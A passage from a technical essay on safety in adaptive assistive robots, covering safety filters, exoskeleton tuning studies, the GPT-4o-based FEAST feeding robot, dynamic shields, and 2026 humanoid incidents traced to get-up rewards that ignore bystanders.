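Sometimes no safe command exists. If a person steps out of a doorway half a metre in front of a cart moving at 2 metres per second, the cart can stop in time only if the friction coefficient is at least 0.41. On the wet floor, it hits the person at about 1 metre per second even with full braking. The only remedy is to drive more slowly past doorways, so the designers have to account for people not yet visible when they define the safe set. Feng and colleagues require a proof that the shield always has a safe command available, but their train only has to stop before a fixed point.

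Requirements can also conflict. An arm between two people may be unable to move away from one without approaching the other. Designers sometimes let the filter break a limit at a penalty so that it always finds some command, but the limit is then no longer guaranteed. Many fallbacks also rely on the robot being able to stop, but a drone has to keep flying and a humanoid may fall when its motors switch off.

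The safe set itself can be wrong. For example, a filter may keep a kitchen robot's arm 10 centimetres away from people while the knife in its gripper extends 20 centimetres beyond the arm. The robot can then cut someone while satisfying every condition in the proof. A safe set that was right at first can also become wrong when the user's needs change, unless the shield allows for changing limits.

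Finally, the filter calculates h from sensor readings. If a distance sensor can be wrong by up to 5 centimetres, the designers can subtract 5 centimetres from h. But a laser scanner's beam may pass through a glass door, so that the scanner measures the distance to the wall 3 metres behind it. The filter then lets the cart approach the door at full speed, even if the exact friction of the floor is known. The cart needs another sensor that can detect glass, such as ultrasound.

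## Exoskeletons that adjust their help to the wearer

A powered exoskeleton is a frame with motors that add torque at the hips, knees or ankles. Its wearer can rarely say precisely what help they need, such as how much torque the left ankle should get halfway through each stride. The controller therefore has to infer this from the wearer's body, which responds to the help it gets. *Exo-plore* (2026) points out that wearers change how they move and which muscles they use, and that these changes can reduce the benefits designers predicted for an unchanged gait.

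### Searching for the best pattern

Researchers usually assume that the wearer wants to spend less energy. In human-in-the-loop optimisation, a program looks for the torque pattern that achieves this while the person walks. For an ankle exoskeleton, the pattern often has four settings: the peak torque, its timing within the stride, and how long the torque takes to rise and to fall. Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, describe the laboratory procedure:

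1. The program draws eight patterns at random around its current best guess.
2. The wearer walks on a treadmill for two minutes with each pattern, while a mask measures oxygen and carbon dioxide. The program estimates energy use from these measurements.
3. The program ranks the patterns, moves its guess towards the better ones and adjusts how widely it searches.
4. It draws eight new patterns around the new guess and repeats.

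In a common version of step 3, the new guess is a weighted average of the four best patterns:

new guess = 0.53·p₁ + 0.29·p₂ + 0.14·p₃ + 0.04·p₄

where p₁ is the best. If their peak torques were 30, 40, 35 and 50 newton metres, the next round would centre on about 34. The formula uses only the ranking, so the program doesn't need to know how much better one pattern is than another. Each round takes 16 minutes because breath responds slowly to what the muscles are doing.

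Zhang and colleagues (2017) used this method with 11 people who wore an exoskeleton on one ankle. After about an hour of optimisation, they used 24% less energy on average than with the exoskeleton switched off. This figure doesn't account for the effort of carrying the device. After the session, a standard, untuned pattern of assistance also saved more energy than it had in an earlier experiment with the same exoskeleton. Zhang and colleagues suggested that trying many patterns had helped people learn to use the device, so the optimised settings may account for only part of the 24%.

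### Ankle movement instead of breath

Slade and colleagues replaced the mask with a sensor at the ankle. They trained a simple statistical model on an earlier experiment, in which ten people had walked with about 3,600 patterns. For two patterns i and j, the model estimates the probability that i costs less energy:

p[i,j] = 1 / (1 + e^(−W·(z[i] − z[j])))

Here z is a list of 64 numbers: the ankle's angle and speed at 30 points in the stride, plus the four settings. W holds the model's weights. A pattern's score is the sum of its probabilities against all the others, and the scores determine the ranking. The method needed only 30 seconds per pattern. In tests with nine people, it took 32 minutes to find settings as good as those from breath measurements, which took four times as long.

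Ten people then walked outdoors for an hour in short bouts, wearing a battery-powered exoskeleton on each ankle that adjusted its own settings. Afterwards, they walked 9% faster with the exoskeletons than in normal shoes and used 17% less energy per unit of distance. On a treadmill at 1.5 metres per second, they used 23% less energy. These comparisons are more useful than one with a switched-off exoskeleton because they include the effect of the device's weight.

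The outdoor results are promising but not overwhelming, with p-values of 0.031 for speed and 0.039 for energy. Personal settings gave roughly twice the benefit of average ones. However, Slade and colleagues took the average settings from treadmill tests, and they acknowledge that averages from outdoor walking might have done better. All the participants had practised with powered ankle exoskeletons for at least eight hours. The model learned how ankle movement relates to energy use from ten people's data, and this relationship may not hold for somebody with a stiff ankle.

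### Training without a wearer

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, tried to avoid any tuning on people. They simulated a 208-muscle body wearing a hip exoskeleton, and trained one network to move the body, another to coordinate its muscles and a third to control the exoskeleton. Training rewarded the third network for reducing muscle work. The simulated wearer learned to walk, run and climb stairs from one person's recorded movements, with ten seconds for each activity. As in the training of OpenAI's robot hand, the simulation randomly varied physical properties, including muscle strength and the exoskeleton's mass.

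Luo and colleagues trained the controller for eight hours on one graphics processor, then put it on a real 3.2-kilogram exoskeleton. The controller uses only the angles and speeds of the thighs over the last 0.03 seconds. They report that, compared with wearing no exoskeleton, people used 24.3% less energy when walking, 13.1% less when running and 15.4% less when climbing stairs. Eight people took part in each test.

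A later preprint, *Experiment-free learning of exoskeleton assistance remains an unsolved problem*, disputes these results. It argues that they violate physiological limits on the relationship between mechanical power and the energy muscles use, and that nobody can verify the algorithm without executable code. Luo and colleagues published only pseudocode, an outline of the program. A rough calculation illustrates this kind of limit. Muscles are about 25% efficient, so a motor that takes over one joule of muscle work saves about four joules of metabolic energy. The reported saving in walking was 0.72 watts per kilogram of body weight. If the exoskeleton helped only by taking over work, it would have to supply at least 0.18 watts per kilogram, and more to make up for its own weight. The objection is serious enough that the percentages need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

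### When wearer and machine both adapt

Collins and Atkeson write in *Individualized Co Robotics* that learning to walk with an exoskeleton takes hours, longer than most experiments last. Practice can therefore distort the optimisation program's comparison of assistance patterns. Suppose it lowers a beginner's energy use by 0.1% per minute. In a round of eight two-minute trials, the last pattern would look 1.4% better than the first even if the two were equally good. Fatigue could have the opposite effect. Recruiting experienced wearers, as Slade and colleagues did, reduces the problem in a study, but commercial exoskeletons also have to work for beginners.

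Wearer and machine can also overcorrect together. Suppose a hill demands 20 newton metres more at the ankle. Let e be the torque still missing. At each step the wearer adds α·e and the exoskeleton adds β·e, so what remains is

e_new = (1 − α − β)·e

Suppose a wearer and an exoskeleton together produce 20 newton metres too little torque, and at each step the wearer corrects a fraction α of the gap while the exoskeleton corrects a fraction β. Either could close the gap in one step by correcting all of it alone. If both do so, α and β are both 1, and the shortage of 20 becomes an excess of 20, then a shortage again, indefinitely. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.6, the gap closes smoothly, but the exoskeleton supplies 15 of the 20 missing newton metres because it adapts three times as fast as the wearer. That may suit a tired hiker, but a patient who is supposed to rebuild strength would get too little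 exercise.

### How much history to average

A controller that adapts slowly avoids some of this trouble, but it may still be responding to the previous hill. Suppose each step gives it an estimate of the best torque, with a random error of standard deviation σ, and it averages the last N estimates. Averaging reduces the random error to σ/√N. If the best torque rises by c per step, however, the average lags by c·(N − 1)/2, because its data are on average (N − 1)/2 steps old. The expected squared error is

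σ²/N + c²·(N − 1)²/4

With σ = 5 newton metres and a path that gets steadily steeper, so that c = 0.1, the errors in newton metres are:

| Steps averaged | Random error | Lag | Both combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 17 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The best averaging window here is about 17 steps. If the need changed ten times more slowly, the best window would be about 80 steps, and if the need didn't change at all, a longer window would always be better. The controller doesn't have the value of c in advance, and the same person may need a short window on a hilly path and a long one on a treadmill.

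Long averaging windows are especially hard to use in everyday walking. Slade and colleagues cite data showing that 90% of walking bouts last fewer than 100 steps, so a 100-step average would usually include data from an earlier bout at a different speed. Their controller avoids this by keeping separate settings for different speeds. It estimates the speed of each step from stride duration and uses the matching settings for the next step. The optimisation then only has to track slow changes, such as those in the wearer's skill. Neural-Fly similarly uses fixed features for the drone's motion and slowly changing coefficients for the wind.

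Such a division works only for causes the controller can measure. Slade and colleagues found that the best torque pattern also changed on a slope, and stride duration alone may not reveal a slope. *A Gait-Conditioned Human-in-the-Loop Optimization Framework Based on Gait–Assistance–Response Relationship Model* (2026) likewise starts from the finding that the same assistance affects the body differently depending on the user and the gait.

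### What wearers prefer

Even a perfect measurement of energy use might not show what the wearer wants. *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons* (Ingraham, Remy and Rouse, 2022) measured the preferences of people walking with powered exoskeletons on both ankles. The 24 participants (*Letting exoskeleton users choose their own settings dynamic walking 2020*, Exoskeleton Report, 2022) adjusted the size and timing of the peak torque by feel, without seeing the values, and reliably found their preferred settings again. Robohub's *Exoskeletons with personalize your own settings* reports that their height and weight, which experts often use to tune such devices, had no effect on the choice.

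Unlike that study, *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how the preferred settings affected energy use. Eleven healthy people wearing a hip exoskeleton used a thumbstick to adjust four timings until they were satisfied, which took 10.9 minutes on average. With their chosen settings, they used 16.6% less energy than with the motors providing no torque, and an estimated 13.1% less than without the exoskeleton.

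Different people chose timings up to 22.5% of a stride apart. Yet when Schäfer and colleagues shifted a person's preferred timings by up to 8% of a stride, energy use did not change significantly. A program that minimizes energy use could therefore easily select a timing within that range that the wearer dislikes. Some of the variation between people may be chance, because they stopped searching as soon as they were satisfied. But wearers made repeatable choices in the study by Ingraham and colleagues, which suggests that they notice such differences.

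The participants also felt less in control of their movements with the help they had chosen. On a questionnaire scale from 0 to 1, their average score fell from 0.80 without torque to 0.49 with it. A designer could add comfort and control to the objective, but Schäfer and colleagues note that nobody knows how to weight them. Asking the wearer avoids the need to choose weights, although a wearer may not feel harm that builds up slowly, such as extra load on a knee.

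### Limits on the help

An exoskeleton moves a person's joints directly, so its maximum torque is a basic safety limit. Schäfer and colleagues limited theirs to 12 newton metres, about 17% of the hip's peak extension torque in walking. The outdoor exoskeleton could produce 54 newton metres, 50% to 75% of the participants' own ankle torque in walking. That would match or exceed the torque of a patient whose ankle produces half as much, so a limit that lets a healthy person overpower the exoskeleton may not protect a weaker person.

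Limiting how fast the torque changes gives the wearer time to react to a controller's mistake. At a limit of 100 newton metres per second, an error lasting a tenth of a second can add at most 10 newton metres. But a useful push at the ankle may have to rise to 50 newton metres in a quarter of a second, which requires a rate of 200 newton metres per second. A designer can let the torque rise quickly within each stride and limit how much the pattern changes from one stride to the next. This protects against a bad update of the settings but not against a push at the wrong moment. Luo and colleagues reward smooth assistance in training and filter the commands on the real device.

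Searching for good patterns of help carries a risk, because the program has to try some bad ones while the wearer walks. Designers can limit the search to patterns they have already found tolerable, and let the wearer reject a pattern or switch off the help immediately.

The controller designed by Luo and colleagues sets its torque to zero when the hip's range of motion differs by more than 50% from the recorded gait. This is a sensible fallback for a healthy person, but a patient who depends on the help could fall if it disappeared mid-step. A patient's gait is also more likely to trigger the fallback.

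### Patients

The participants in these energy trials could walk without help. Luo and colleagues say their controller cannot be directly applied to people with gait impairments. In 2024 their team was in the early stages of testing the method with older adults and people with neurological conditions such as cerebral palsy, according to the University of Michigan's *Simulation training improves performance in robotic exoskeletons*.

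Exoskeletons can help such patients. *Improving Walking Economy With an Ankle Exoskeleton Prior to Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* cites a soft exosuit that helped people push off more strongly with their weaker leg after a stroke, and a light ankle exoskeleton that helped people with cerebral palsy walk faster and use less energy. These results don't show that a program can safely find the right settings by trial and error on a patient. An hour of test patterns would also be hard for someone who tires after a few minutes.

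*Pathology-Informed Personalized Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-Stroke Gait Rehabilitation via Simulation-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes to do most of the learning in simulation. The method alters recordings of healthy gait to resemble impaired gait, trains a network on them, and then adjusts only the last part of the network with a few samples from patients. This reduces how much patients have to walk for training, but the simulated impairments must resemble the patient's own.

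The method also has a different aim from the energy trials. It helps only as needed and defines a "safe corridor" for the movement. In a simple version, the motor would apply no force while the knee's angle is within 5 degrees of the target, and beyond that would push harder the further the knee strays. The patient then has to do most of the work. A program that minimized the patient's energy use would tend to take that work away, and its score would improve as the patient got less exercise.

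## A feeding robot that changes its behaviour on request

People who need help eating can often tell a robot what they need, whereas an exoskeleton has to infer its wearer's needs. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that feeds people and changes its behaviour when they ask in ordinary words. The arm can pick up a fork, a mug with a straw or a mouth wiper, and users control it through a web page, head gestures or a button.

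The researchers first interviewed 21 people with conditions such as cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis and spinal cord injury, and collected 46 types of request. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as possible, while another had a breathing tube in the neck and had to eat slowly. Others expected their needs to change as their disease progressed. By the researchers' own count, FEAST can meet 36 of the 46 types, compared with 17 and 15 for two earlier research systems.

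### From a sentence to a setting

Each of the robot's skills is a behaviour tree, a diagram of steps and conditions that the software works through in order. Some steps have settings with a fixed range of permitted values. For picking up a bite, they are

- speed: low, medium or high
- wait before continuing automatically: 5 to 100 seconds
- ask the user for confirmation: yes or no

A spoken or typed request then goes through four steps:

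1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, receives the request together with the behaviour trees and turns it into a list of changes in a fixed format.
2. Ordinary software checks the format and whether the named steps and settings exist. If it finds an error, GPT-4o can try again up to three times.
3. A second check rejects values outside the permitted range. It also rejects any new step except a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a retreat of the arm from a position that the researchers have tested.
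4. GPT-4o writes a short summary of what has changed and what the checks rejected, and the user sees it on the web page.

Users can also ask how the robot is currently set up. GPT-4o answers from the settings and the robot's logs.

These checks run only when a setting changes, unlike a safety filter, which checks every command to the motors. During the meal, the user's safety depends on parts of the robot that GPT-4o cannot alter. The robot stops if it detects a head outside the zone set for that user, if the torques in its joints suggest a collision, or if a sensor fails. When the robot puts food inside the mouth, the user can push the arm away with little force, and the fork's holder breaks at a weak point if the force becomes too high. The user and an experimenter each have an emergency stop button.

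GPT-4o can write new code only to recognize gestures. The user describes a gesture and records three to five examples of it, plus three to five of other movements. GPT-4o then writes a program that detects the gesture from the position of the user's head and face. The program cannot move the arm itself, but its output can start a movement.

### Six meals at home

Two of the paper's co-authors, Aimee Whitneck and Benjamin Howe, tested the robot in their own homes. Whitneck has multiple sclerosis and leans forward to take a bite. Howe has a spinal cord injury and can barely move his head, so the robot has to put food inside his mouth. Each had one meal focused only on eating, one in front of the television and one with other people.

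The robot picked up food in 106 of 122 attempts (87%) and delivered it in 70 of 76 (92%). Both users ate as much as they wanted. The researchers had to intervene 18 times: eight because of the web page, seven because of hardware, two because of a skill and one because of a setting. They don't count two other meals with Howe among the six. One ended early because he ran out of time and the other because the arm fell, probably after a drop in voltage.

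The published log contains 29 requests for changes during the six meals. Judging by the robot's replies, about half took effect as worded. The checks rejected two, and the others took effect only partly or in the wrong way. These are some examples:

| Request | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Retract after every bite | The robot added the step |
| Press a button to finish a drink | The button became necessary for food and mouth wiping too |
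| "Top show" confirmation pages (probably "Stop showing") | The robot added confirmation pages |
| Don't dip the apple in ketchup | The robot would still dip the apple, but less deeply |
| Use "continuous mouth" to signal readiness for a drink | Rejected, because the gesture was called "continuous mouth open" |
| Wait 100 seconds before continuing | Partly accepted, but a researcher had to correct one setting by hand |

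Whitneck needed five requests and two questions to get the button for drinks and wiping but not for food.

An occupational therapist who had not worked on the project also tried the robot. The therapist invented ten situations, made 13 requests and judged that the robot had adapted successfully in all ten situations. But the therapist did not need help eating, and Whitneck and Howe had advised on the design since 2022, so neither test shows how well a newcomer who depends on the robot would manage.

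### "Wait until I stop talking"

Nobody made this request during the six meals, but it is plausible. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) argues that feeding robots used at social meals must respond to the flow of conversation.

FEAST has no setting for speech, and its gesture programs receive no sound. The user could first record a gesture called "mouth still", meaning that the mouth has not moved for three seconds. When the user then asks the robot to wait until they stop talking, GPT-4o could add a wait for "mouth still" before the fork approaches. The change would pass the checks because this type of step is permitted and the gesture exists. The user would read on the web page that the robot now waits for a still mouth. At the next bite, the arm would hold the food in its ready position until the gesture program detected three seconds without mouth movement.

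First, GPT-4o can mistranslate the request. It might apply the change to drinks as well, or add a fixed pause of a few seconds. The checks would accept both errors because they test whether a change is permitted, not whether it is what the user meant. The summary is supposed to reveal such mistakes, but GPT-4o writes that too. When the therapist asked for bites without having to signal first, the system twice confirmed the change, but the robot still waited for an open mouth. A direct question revealed the mistake, and a third wording of the request worked. When Howe asked to end mouth wiping by holding his head still, the system replied that it would keep his head still.

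The robot may also respond differently to the same words on different occasions. A participant noticed this in *VoicePilot* (2024), a study of a speech interface for the commercial feeding robot Obi, although users could often correct the problem. In *Towards an LLM-Based Speech Interface for Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Yuan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2024), each of the 11 older adults had a sheet of example commands beside them, so users may need some instruction even when an interface accepts free speech.

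The second problem is that the sensor signal is ambiguous. A still mouth can mean that the user has finished talking, is listening or is thinking of a word. Suppose a user's pauses while talking follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one second, so that the chance of a pause lasting longer than T seconds is e^(−T). If the user pauses 60 times while food is waiting, a robot that waits for three seconds of stillness starts the fork too early about three times per meal. Waiting five seconds reduces this to about 0.4 times per meal, but makes a meal of 30 bites a minute longer than the three-second wait does.

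This assumes that the program detects a still mouth perfectly. Howe's two recorded gestures each had an accuracy of 83.33%, which, with six to ten examples in total, can only mean five correct out of six. GPT-4o's program had also been selected and tuned on those same examples, so its accuracy in a real meal may be lower. Even the standard gestures were sometimes unreliable. When Whitneck leaned down to drink, the robot mistook this for a nod and took the mug away too soon.

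*WAFFLE* (2025) compared three ways for a robot to decide when to offer the next bite, each judged by 15 people. When people opened their mouths to trigger a bite, all 15 found the timing appropriate while eating alone, but only 11 did in company. With wearable sensors that detect chewing, all 15 found it appropriate alone and 13 in company. With a simple timer, eight did alone and 13 in company. With so few participants, the difference between 11 and 13 could easily be chance. The study gives little reason to think that sensors work better than a timer during conversation.

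Howe avoided the problem by recording a different gesture, holding his mouth open for five seconds, which people rarely do while talking. This deliberate signal replaces a guess about the conversation. However, according to *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022), having to trigger every bite is inconvenient in company and difficult for people with cognitive disabilities.

Finally, a request can conflict with a safety limit. When a user turns to talk to someone at the table, their head may leave its permitted zone. FEAST then stops waiting and enters a safety state. The user might ask it to ignore where they are looking, but it should refuse, because the zone also prevents the arm from following the face of a caregiver standing behind the user.

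### Preferences and limits

A preference is something the user can decide alone, such as the order of the food or whether the robot speaks. A limit protects the user or others from injury, and changing it requires evidence that the new value is safe, which repeating the request does not provide.

FEAST enforces both with the same tool, a range of permitted values. This worked as intended for limits when the therapist asked the robot to bring the wiper within 3 centimetres of the face and it refused. But the range can also block harmless preferences. At dinner with a companion, Whitneck set the waiting time to the maximum of 100 seconds, still felt hurried by the countdown, and wanted to set it much longer next time.

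The correct limit also differs between people. Whitneck asked the robot to bring everything as close as possible, but it stopped 7 centimetres away, which was too far. The researchers lowered the limit to 6 centimetres during the meal and noted that Whitneck needed the change, but the log has no record of a test at the new distance. A request can be good evidence that a limit is wrong for someone, but someone still has to check what happens at a smaller distance when that person coughs or has a spasm. Speed may also need a limit for a user with a breathing tube, even though it is a preference for a user who swallows easily.

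Even fixed rules can be relaxed in practice. Jenamani and colleagues write that they allow only the soft silicone fork when the robot stops outside the mouth, but Whitneck, who ate this way, used a metal fork at every meal. The rule may have been meant for food placed inside the mouth, for which Howe used the silicone fork.

Some formal languages let designers specify the distinction. *Optimal by Design* (Elrakaiby, Spoletini and Nuseibeh, 2020) describes one with 14 types of requirement, including strict ones that must hold throughout a period and best-effort ones that may lapse. The paper's example is a restaurant robot that has to serve hot food and keep its battery charged. However, every requirement has a reward, and the software chooses the behaviour with the highest expected total. In principle, enough reward for serving food could outweigh even a strict requirement, so a limit on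 the distance to a face should not be part of such a sum.

### Limits prepared in advance

Some limits have to change while the robot is working. For example, the arm needs to avoid the space on its left only when a companion sits there. Computing a new shield, a filter that replaces unsafe commands, each time a limit changes takes time. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does most of the computation beforehand.

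The designers list all the individual limits that might apply and compute one shield for each. With 20 limits, they need 20 shields, whereas preparing one for every possible combination would take about a million. Each shield stores, for every state x, all the commands from which the robot can still obey that limit forever. If limits 1 and 2 apply at the same time, the program first keeps only the commands that both shields allow:

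C(x) = C₁(x) ∩ C₂(x)

This can still leave the robot with no allowed command. Suppose a delivery robot that cannot stop instantly is approaching a junction, with a spill on the left and a bed on the right. The shield for the spill allows only a right turn and the shield for the bed allows only a left turn, so no command satisfies both. The program removes the junction from the safe states, along with every command that could lead there, and repeats this until every remaining state has an allowed command. The combined shield makes the robot brake before it reaches the junction. Because the stored shields forbid only commands that would eventually break their limits, the combination doesn't exclude any safe behaviour.

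Preparing the shields took a few minutes. Adjusting them took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, and recomputing them from scratch was up to five times slower. No robot violated a limit. Corsi and colleagues call this unsurprising because the shields are correct by construction.

The tests were much simpler than feeding someone at a dinner table. The robot had to navigate around obstacles that never moved, and the program divided the robot's possible states and commands into a grid. The designers also needed a model of the robot's motion and bounds on the disturbances. The grid grows quickly with each added joint, so a seven-joint arm would be far harder to handle.

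Switching shields is also difficult when the robot is already in a state that the new shield forbids. If a fork is 7 centimetres from a face and the minimum distance changes to 10, the new shield provides no action for the fork's current position. In the navigation tests, the robot kept using the old shield until it found a new one that covered its current state. The old shield remained sufficient because the robot treated everything beyond the range of its sensors as unsafe. At a table, the old shield would not protect a companion who suddenly leaned into space that it treated as free. An arm moving at 20 centimetres per second covers 40 centimetres in two seconds, so it would have to stop while the program calculates. That pause is acceptable after a spoken request but not when somebody moves unexpectedly.

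A dynamic shield enforces whichever limits are switched on, but someone still has to decide who may change them. The user could be allowed to add a limit at any time, while removing one might require a therapist.

### Language models that write the whole program

FEAST's language model mostly chooses from predefined options. In *Adaptive Code Generation for Controlling Robots* (Flerlage, Wittkopp and colleagues, 2026), the language model instead writes a complete Python program for a simulated four-legged robot and revises it during the task. The user states a goal, such as moving to all square objects. The model may use only a fixed library of movement functions, and software checks the program's syntax before it runs.

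The model revises the program without a new request from the user. A revision starts when the robot finds a new object, or when a known object turns out to be much larger than it seemed or its description changes substantially. The software saves the position in the program and the values of its variables, so the robot can continue with the new version without starting again.

This is far more flexible than a menu. For example, a program could visit objects in an order that depends on what the robot has already seen. But a syntax check shows only that the program is written correctly. Flerlage and colleagues say that restricting the program to the library ensures safety, but this is true only if the library's functions are safe in every order and with every permitted value. A program containing only "walk forwards" and "turn" can still make a robot fall down a staircase. There is also no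 general method that can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish.

Engineers could put a shield below the program to check its movements. The shield would stop the robot at the stairs but wouldn't detect whether it had visited the wrong objects, and such mistakes also matter for a feeding robot. A program that offers a drink after every bite may be unusable even if it never breaks a distance limit.

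### Flexible or fixed

Even a menu allows more versions than anyone can test separately. If the waiting time is set in whole seconds, the three settings for picking up a bite allow 3 × 96 × 2 = 576 combinations. A second skill with the same settings would bring the total to 331,776. Most of these differences are harmless, since a longer wait doesn't make the arm hit harder. Engineers can focus on testing the extremes of settings that affect each other, such as speed and distance.

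They should test these extremes together. In the first meal, Whitneck asked the robot to move as fast as it could, come as close as possible and skip the confirmation pages. FEAST checks each value separately, so it would accept all three if each were within its range. But a fast fork that stops near the face leaves less time to react, and without a confirmation page the user has one less chance to stop it.

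If a feeding robot's behaviour is fixed, testers can repeat it hundreds of times and caregivers can learn what to expect. Whitneck and Howe, who used an adjustable robot, often forgot which settings they had chosen and which gesture the robot was waiting for. They asked the researchers 20 questions during the six meals, although they knew the project well.

But a robot whose behaviour they could not change would have served them badly. Whitneck could not have replaced the nod that kept making the robot take the mug away, and the same way of delivering food would not have suited both users. Control over the robot also helped when it made mistakes. Sometimes it went back to the plate for another bite while food was still on the fork. The users then told it to skewer an empty spot, so the food stayed on the fork and they could try again to eat it. Both rated their control and independence higher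 with the robot than with their human caregivers.

A reasonable compromise would be to save a few tested profiles, such as one for eating alone and one for eating in company. A therapist could test each profile with its user at the highest permitted speed and the smallest permitted distance. The user could then freely change the voice, the waiting times and the order of the food. FEAST doesn't yet offer this, because users need a researcher's help to load settings from an earlier meal. The drawback of such profiles is that a user whose condition gets worse over a weekend might have to wait until Monday for a limit to change, and a caregiver might have to take over some of the feeding until then.

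## Humanoid robots that struck people in 2026

The feeding robot's arm can stop at any point in a meal without falling over, but a humanoid robot has to keep its motors working to stay upright. When it does fall, its controller may swing its arms and legs to get up. In 2026, several videos of humanoids hitting people or thrashing near them spread widely online. The best-known ones show, or probably show, the G1 from Unitree, which also makes the four-legged A1 and Go2. The G1 weighs about 32 kilograms according to Ta Nea's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026), and its head is about 1.24 metres above the ground when it stands.

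### Four incidents

In February, a Unitree G1 lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China. Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes footage in which a man who appeared to be the operator tried to grab the robot. It hit the ground with its limbs thrashing and struck him in the nose, and he later squatted on the ground, bleeding. The article includes no statement from Unitree or the authorities. Its explanation comes from Eren Chen, who shared the video and says he works for Booster Robotics, another humanoid maker. Chen wrote that Unitree trains the robot to do "whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". He also mentioned a possible fracture, which the article doesn't confirm.

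On 1 June, a humanoid kicked a boy in the abdomen at an amusement park in Urumqi, in north-western China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as a likely G1, reports that it was performing martial-arts moves near children without clear barriers, and lists the exact cause as not established. NDTV reports that the boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt but criticized the staff for responding slowly. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, reports that the boy leaned in close during a programmed spinning kick. If so, the controller worked as intended, and the mistake was to let a child stand within the robot's reach. Lim also gives the force of the kick as 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10-kilogram object, but 100 newtons is about what such an object weighs at rest. The force of a blow depends on how fast the foot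 moves and how quickly the body stops it.

The August video, from the World Robot Conference in Beijing, shows a humanoid lying on the exhibition floor and repeatedly moving its arms and legs while staff try to intervene. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* says the robot had "reportedly" lost the connection to its remote controller. It mentions no injury and doesn't name the maker. A lost connection would explain only part of what happened. If the policy runs on the robot's own computer, the robot can keep moving without a remote, and what it does next depends on what its designers planned for that case.

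In September, a humanoid kicked at its engineer during a public demonstration in China. According to Khaama Press, he avoided one kick, but another knocked the remote controller out of his hands. He picked it up and regained control of the robot. Nobody was hurt, and neither the developers nor the authorities announced a cause. *Un robot devient fou et se déchaîne (encore) sur un humain* (Filankembo, 2026), a French report of what appears to be the same event, describes many kicks and punches rather than two kicks. The robot finished with a gesture like a martial-arts bow, so it may have been running a recorded routine while the engineer stood too close, but this is a guess.

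A robot can hit someone without malfunctioning. In December 2025, a Unitree G1 copying an engineer's movements kicked him, according to the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). He had been doing martial-arts moves, so the robot may have copied a kick.

### A reward for standing up

Chen's explanation fits how researchers train robots to get up. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, published the full list of rewards for a policy that they ran on a real G1. One of the largest is

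5·(e^h − 1)

where h is the height of the robot's head in metres. With the head 10 centimetres above the floor, this gives about 0.5 points per time step. At standing height it gives about 12. The penalty for energy use is tiny in comparison. A policy trained only with this first set of rewards used about 1,300 watts while getting up, which cost it 0.13 points per step. Other penalties discourage jerky commands and movements beyond the limits of the joints.

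None of the rewards or penalties concerns people. The policy also cannot detect people, because it receives only the tilt and rotation of the robot's body and the angles and speeds of its joints. The paper's safety scores measure how close the motors come to their limits, since exceeding those limits could damage the robot.

With these rewards, the first policy learned to get up in less than a second. He et al. considered this motion unsafe, so they slowed it to eight seconds and trained a second policy to imitate it under stricter limits. On the real robot, the final policy took about six seconds. The published method does restrain the robot, but it does so to protect the hardware.

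A simple calculation shows what leaving out bystanders does. Suppose a robot scores 1 point for each second it stands during the ten seconds after a fall. A violent get-up takes two seconds and scores 8, and a gentle one takes six seconds and scores 4. When somebody is within reach, the violent one hits them in 20% of falls and the gentle one in 2%. Training without a penalty for hitting people selects the violent version. With a penalty of C points per hit and a person always nearby, the gentle version wins when

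4 − 0.02·C > 8 − 0.20·C

which means that C has to be above about 22. If somebody is nearby in only one fall out of ten, and the robot can't sense them, C has to be above about 220, and the robot will then get up slowly even when it is alone. A robot that could detect people could get up quickly when alone and wait when it is not.

Training for robustness may increase the danger. heise online's *HoST makes every humanoid robot stand up* describes a demonstration in which a G1 gets up even though a man keeps hitting it to prevent this. Huang, Ren and colleagues present the HoST method in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*. This robustness is useful on rough ground, but a policy that senses only the robot's own body resists an operator trying to hold the robot down as it would any other disturbance.

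Humanoids also get up faster than they used to, which leaves people less time to step back. In early 2025, Unitree's get-up controller took about 11 seconds. In 30 hardware trials for *ReLoco* (2026), a humanoid took 2.64 seconds on average.

### What would confirm Chen's explanation

There are also reasons for doubt. If Chen does work for Booster Robotics, he was criticizing a competitor. The 11-second controller that He and colleagues tested replayed a hand-designed motion rather than using a learned policy, and it worked only when the robot lay on its back. Unitree has since advertised an "Anti-Gravity" mode that, according to Stuff, is meant to let the robot recover quickly after a fall. None of this shows which software was running in February.

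A policy that was never rewarded for standing up could also thrash. If the robot was running a policy trained to dance while keeping its balance, lying on the floor with a man pulling at it would be far outside that training, and the policy might keep sending commands that make sense only for a standing robot. Futurism notes that fallen G1s in other videos often thrash, but not always. Both explanations are consistent with this, since the robots may have been running different software.

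Unitree could settle the question with the robot's logs, which should record the active policy and its commands after the fall. Engineers could also repeat the fall next to a crash-test dummy, with the recovery function on and then off. If the thrashing stopped when they switched it off, Chen would be right about the immediate cause. To find out whether bystanders were left out of the training, they would also need to see the rewards and the policy's inputs.

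### Stopping a robot that has to balance

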